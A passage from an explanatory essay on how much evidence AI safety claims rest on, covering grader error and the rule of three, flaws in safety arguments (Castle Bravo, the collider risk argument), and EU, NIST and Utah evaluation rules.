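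Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share doesn't describe the whole field. The correction matters when failures are rare, because a grader that marks everything as a success will agree with people nearly every time.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the rule of three. If it detects a share *d* of them, a clean record of *n* runs supports a limit of only

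3 / (*n* × *d*).

If a grader notices only half of all failures, 30,000 clean runs support a claim of at most one failure in 5,000 runs, instead of one in 10,000. In Utah, if the reviewing doctors noticed half of the wrong prescriptions, 500 clean reviews would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. Testers can estimate *d* by planting failures and counting how many are caught. The state could add invented patients with plainly unsuitable prescriptions to the cases the doctors review, as researchers proposed to do with DNA laboratories.

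### When the argument itself is wrong

In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction, and greater care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected that error.

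Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined this kind of mistake in *Probing the Improbable*. Their main example was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. When an argument gives a disaster a tiny probability, they pointed out, the argument may be more likely to contain a serious flaw than the disaster is to happen. The full probability has two parts:

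P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If one in 1,000 such cases is seriously flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the case is flawed, the total chance is about one in a million. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would barely change that total. Reducing it much would require making a flaw less likely, or making the system safer even if the safety case is wrong.

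A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily make disaster likely, because the risk can be tiny even if the argument is wrong. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years, so an error in one theoretical calculation would hardly make the Earth's destruction probable. A second argument helps most when it shares no assumptions with the first. AI systems rarely have a comparable record, so a claim that the risk is one in a billion mostly expresses confidence in somebody's reasoning.

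### What the rules ask for

Rules for AI differ in whether they call for evidence about a model or about a system. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's requirements for models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and relies mainly on model evaluations. But developers who follow it are also expected to consider the software that people may build around a model, test the model with tools like those it will probably be used with, and keep monitoring it after release. They can do all this without measuring how often any particular product gives the right result.

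The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which the EU is phasing in, require system tests. Providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose, and must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. However, the "system" in these rules is the product, so for a hospital that buys it, the declared accuracy is still that of a component. The hospital is responsible for the input data it controls, but the rules don't require anyone to publish a single accuracy figure for the product and the hospital's records together.

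In the United States, NIST's advice on realistic test sets is part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's ARIA programme, which began in 2024, goes further by testing applications at three levels: the model's behaviour, deliberate attempts to make the application misbehave, and field tests with ordinary users. Other NIST work focuses more on the model. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and in February it started an initiative on standards for agents.

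The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can ask for more direct evidence than any of these bodies because it oversees one product for one condition in one state. It can require a count of prescriptions for actual patients and stop the pilot if the count is bad. A regulator of general-purpose models has no single outcome to count.
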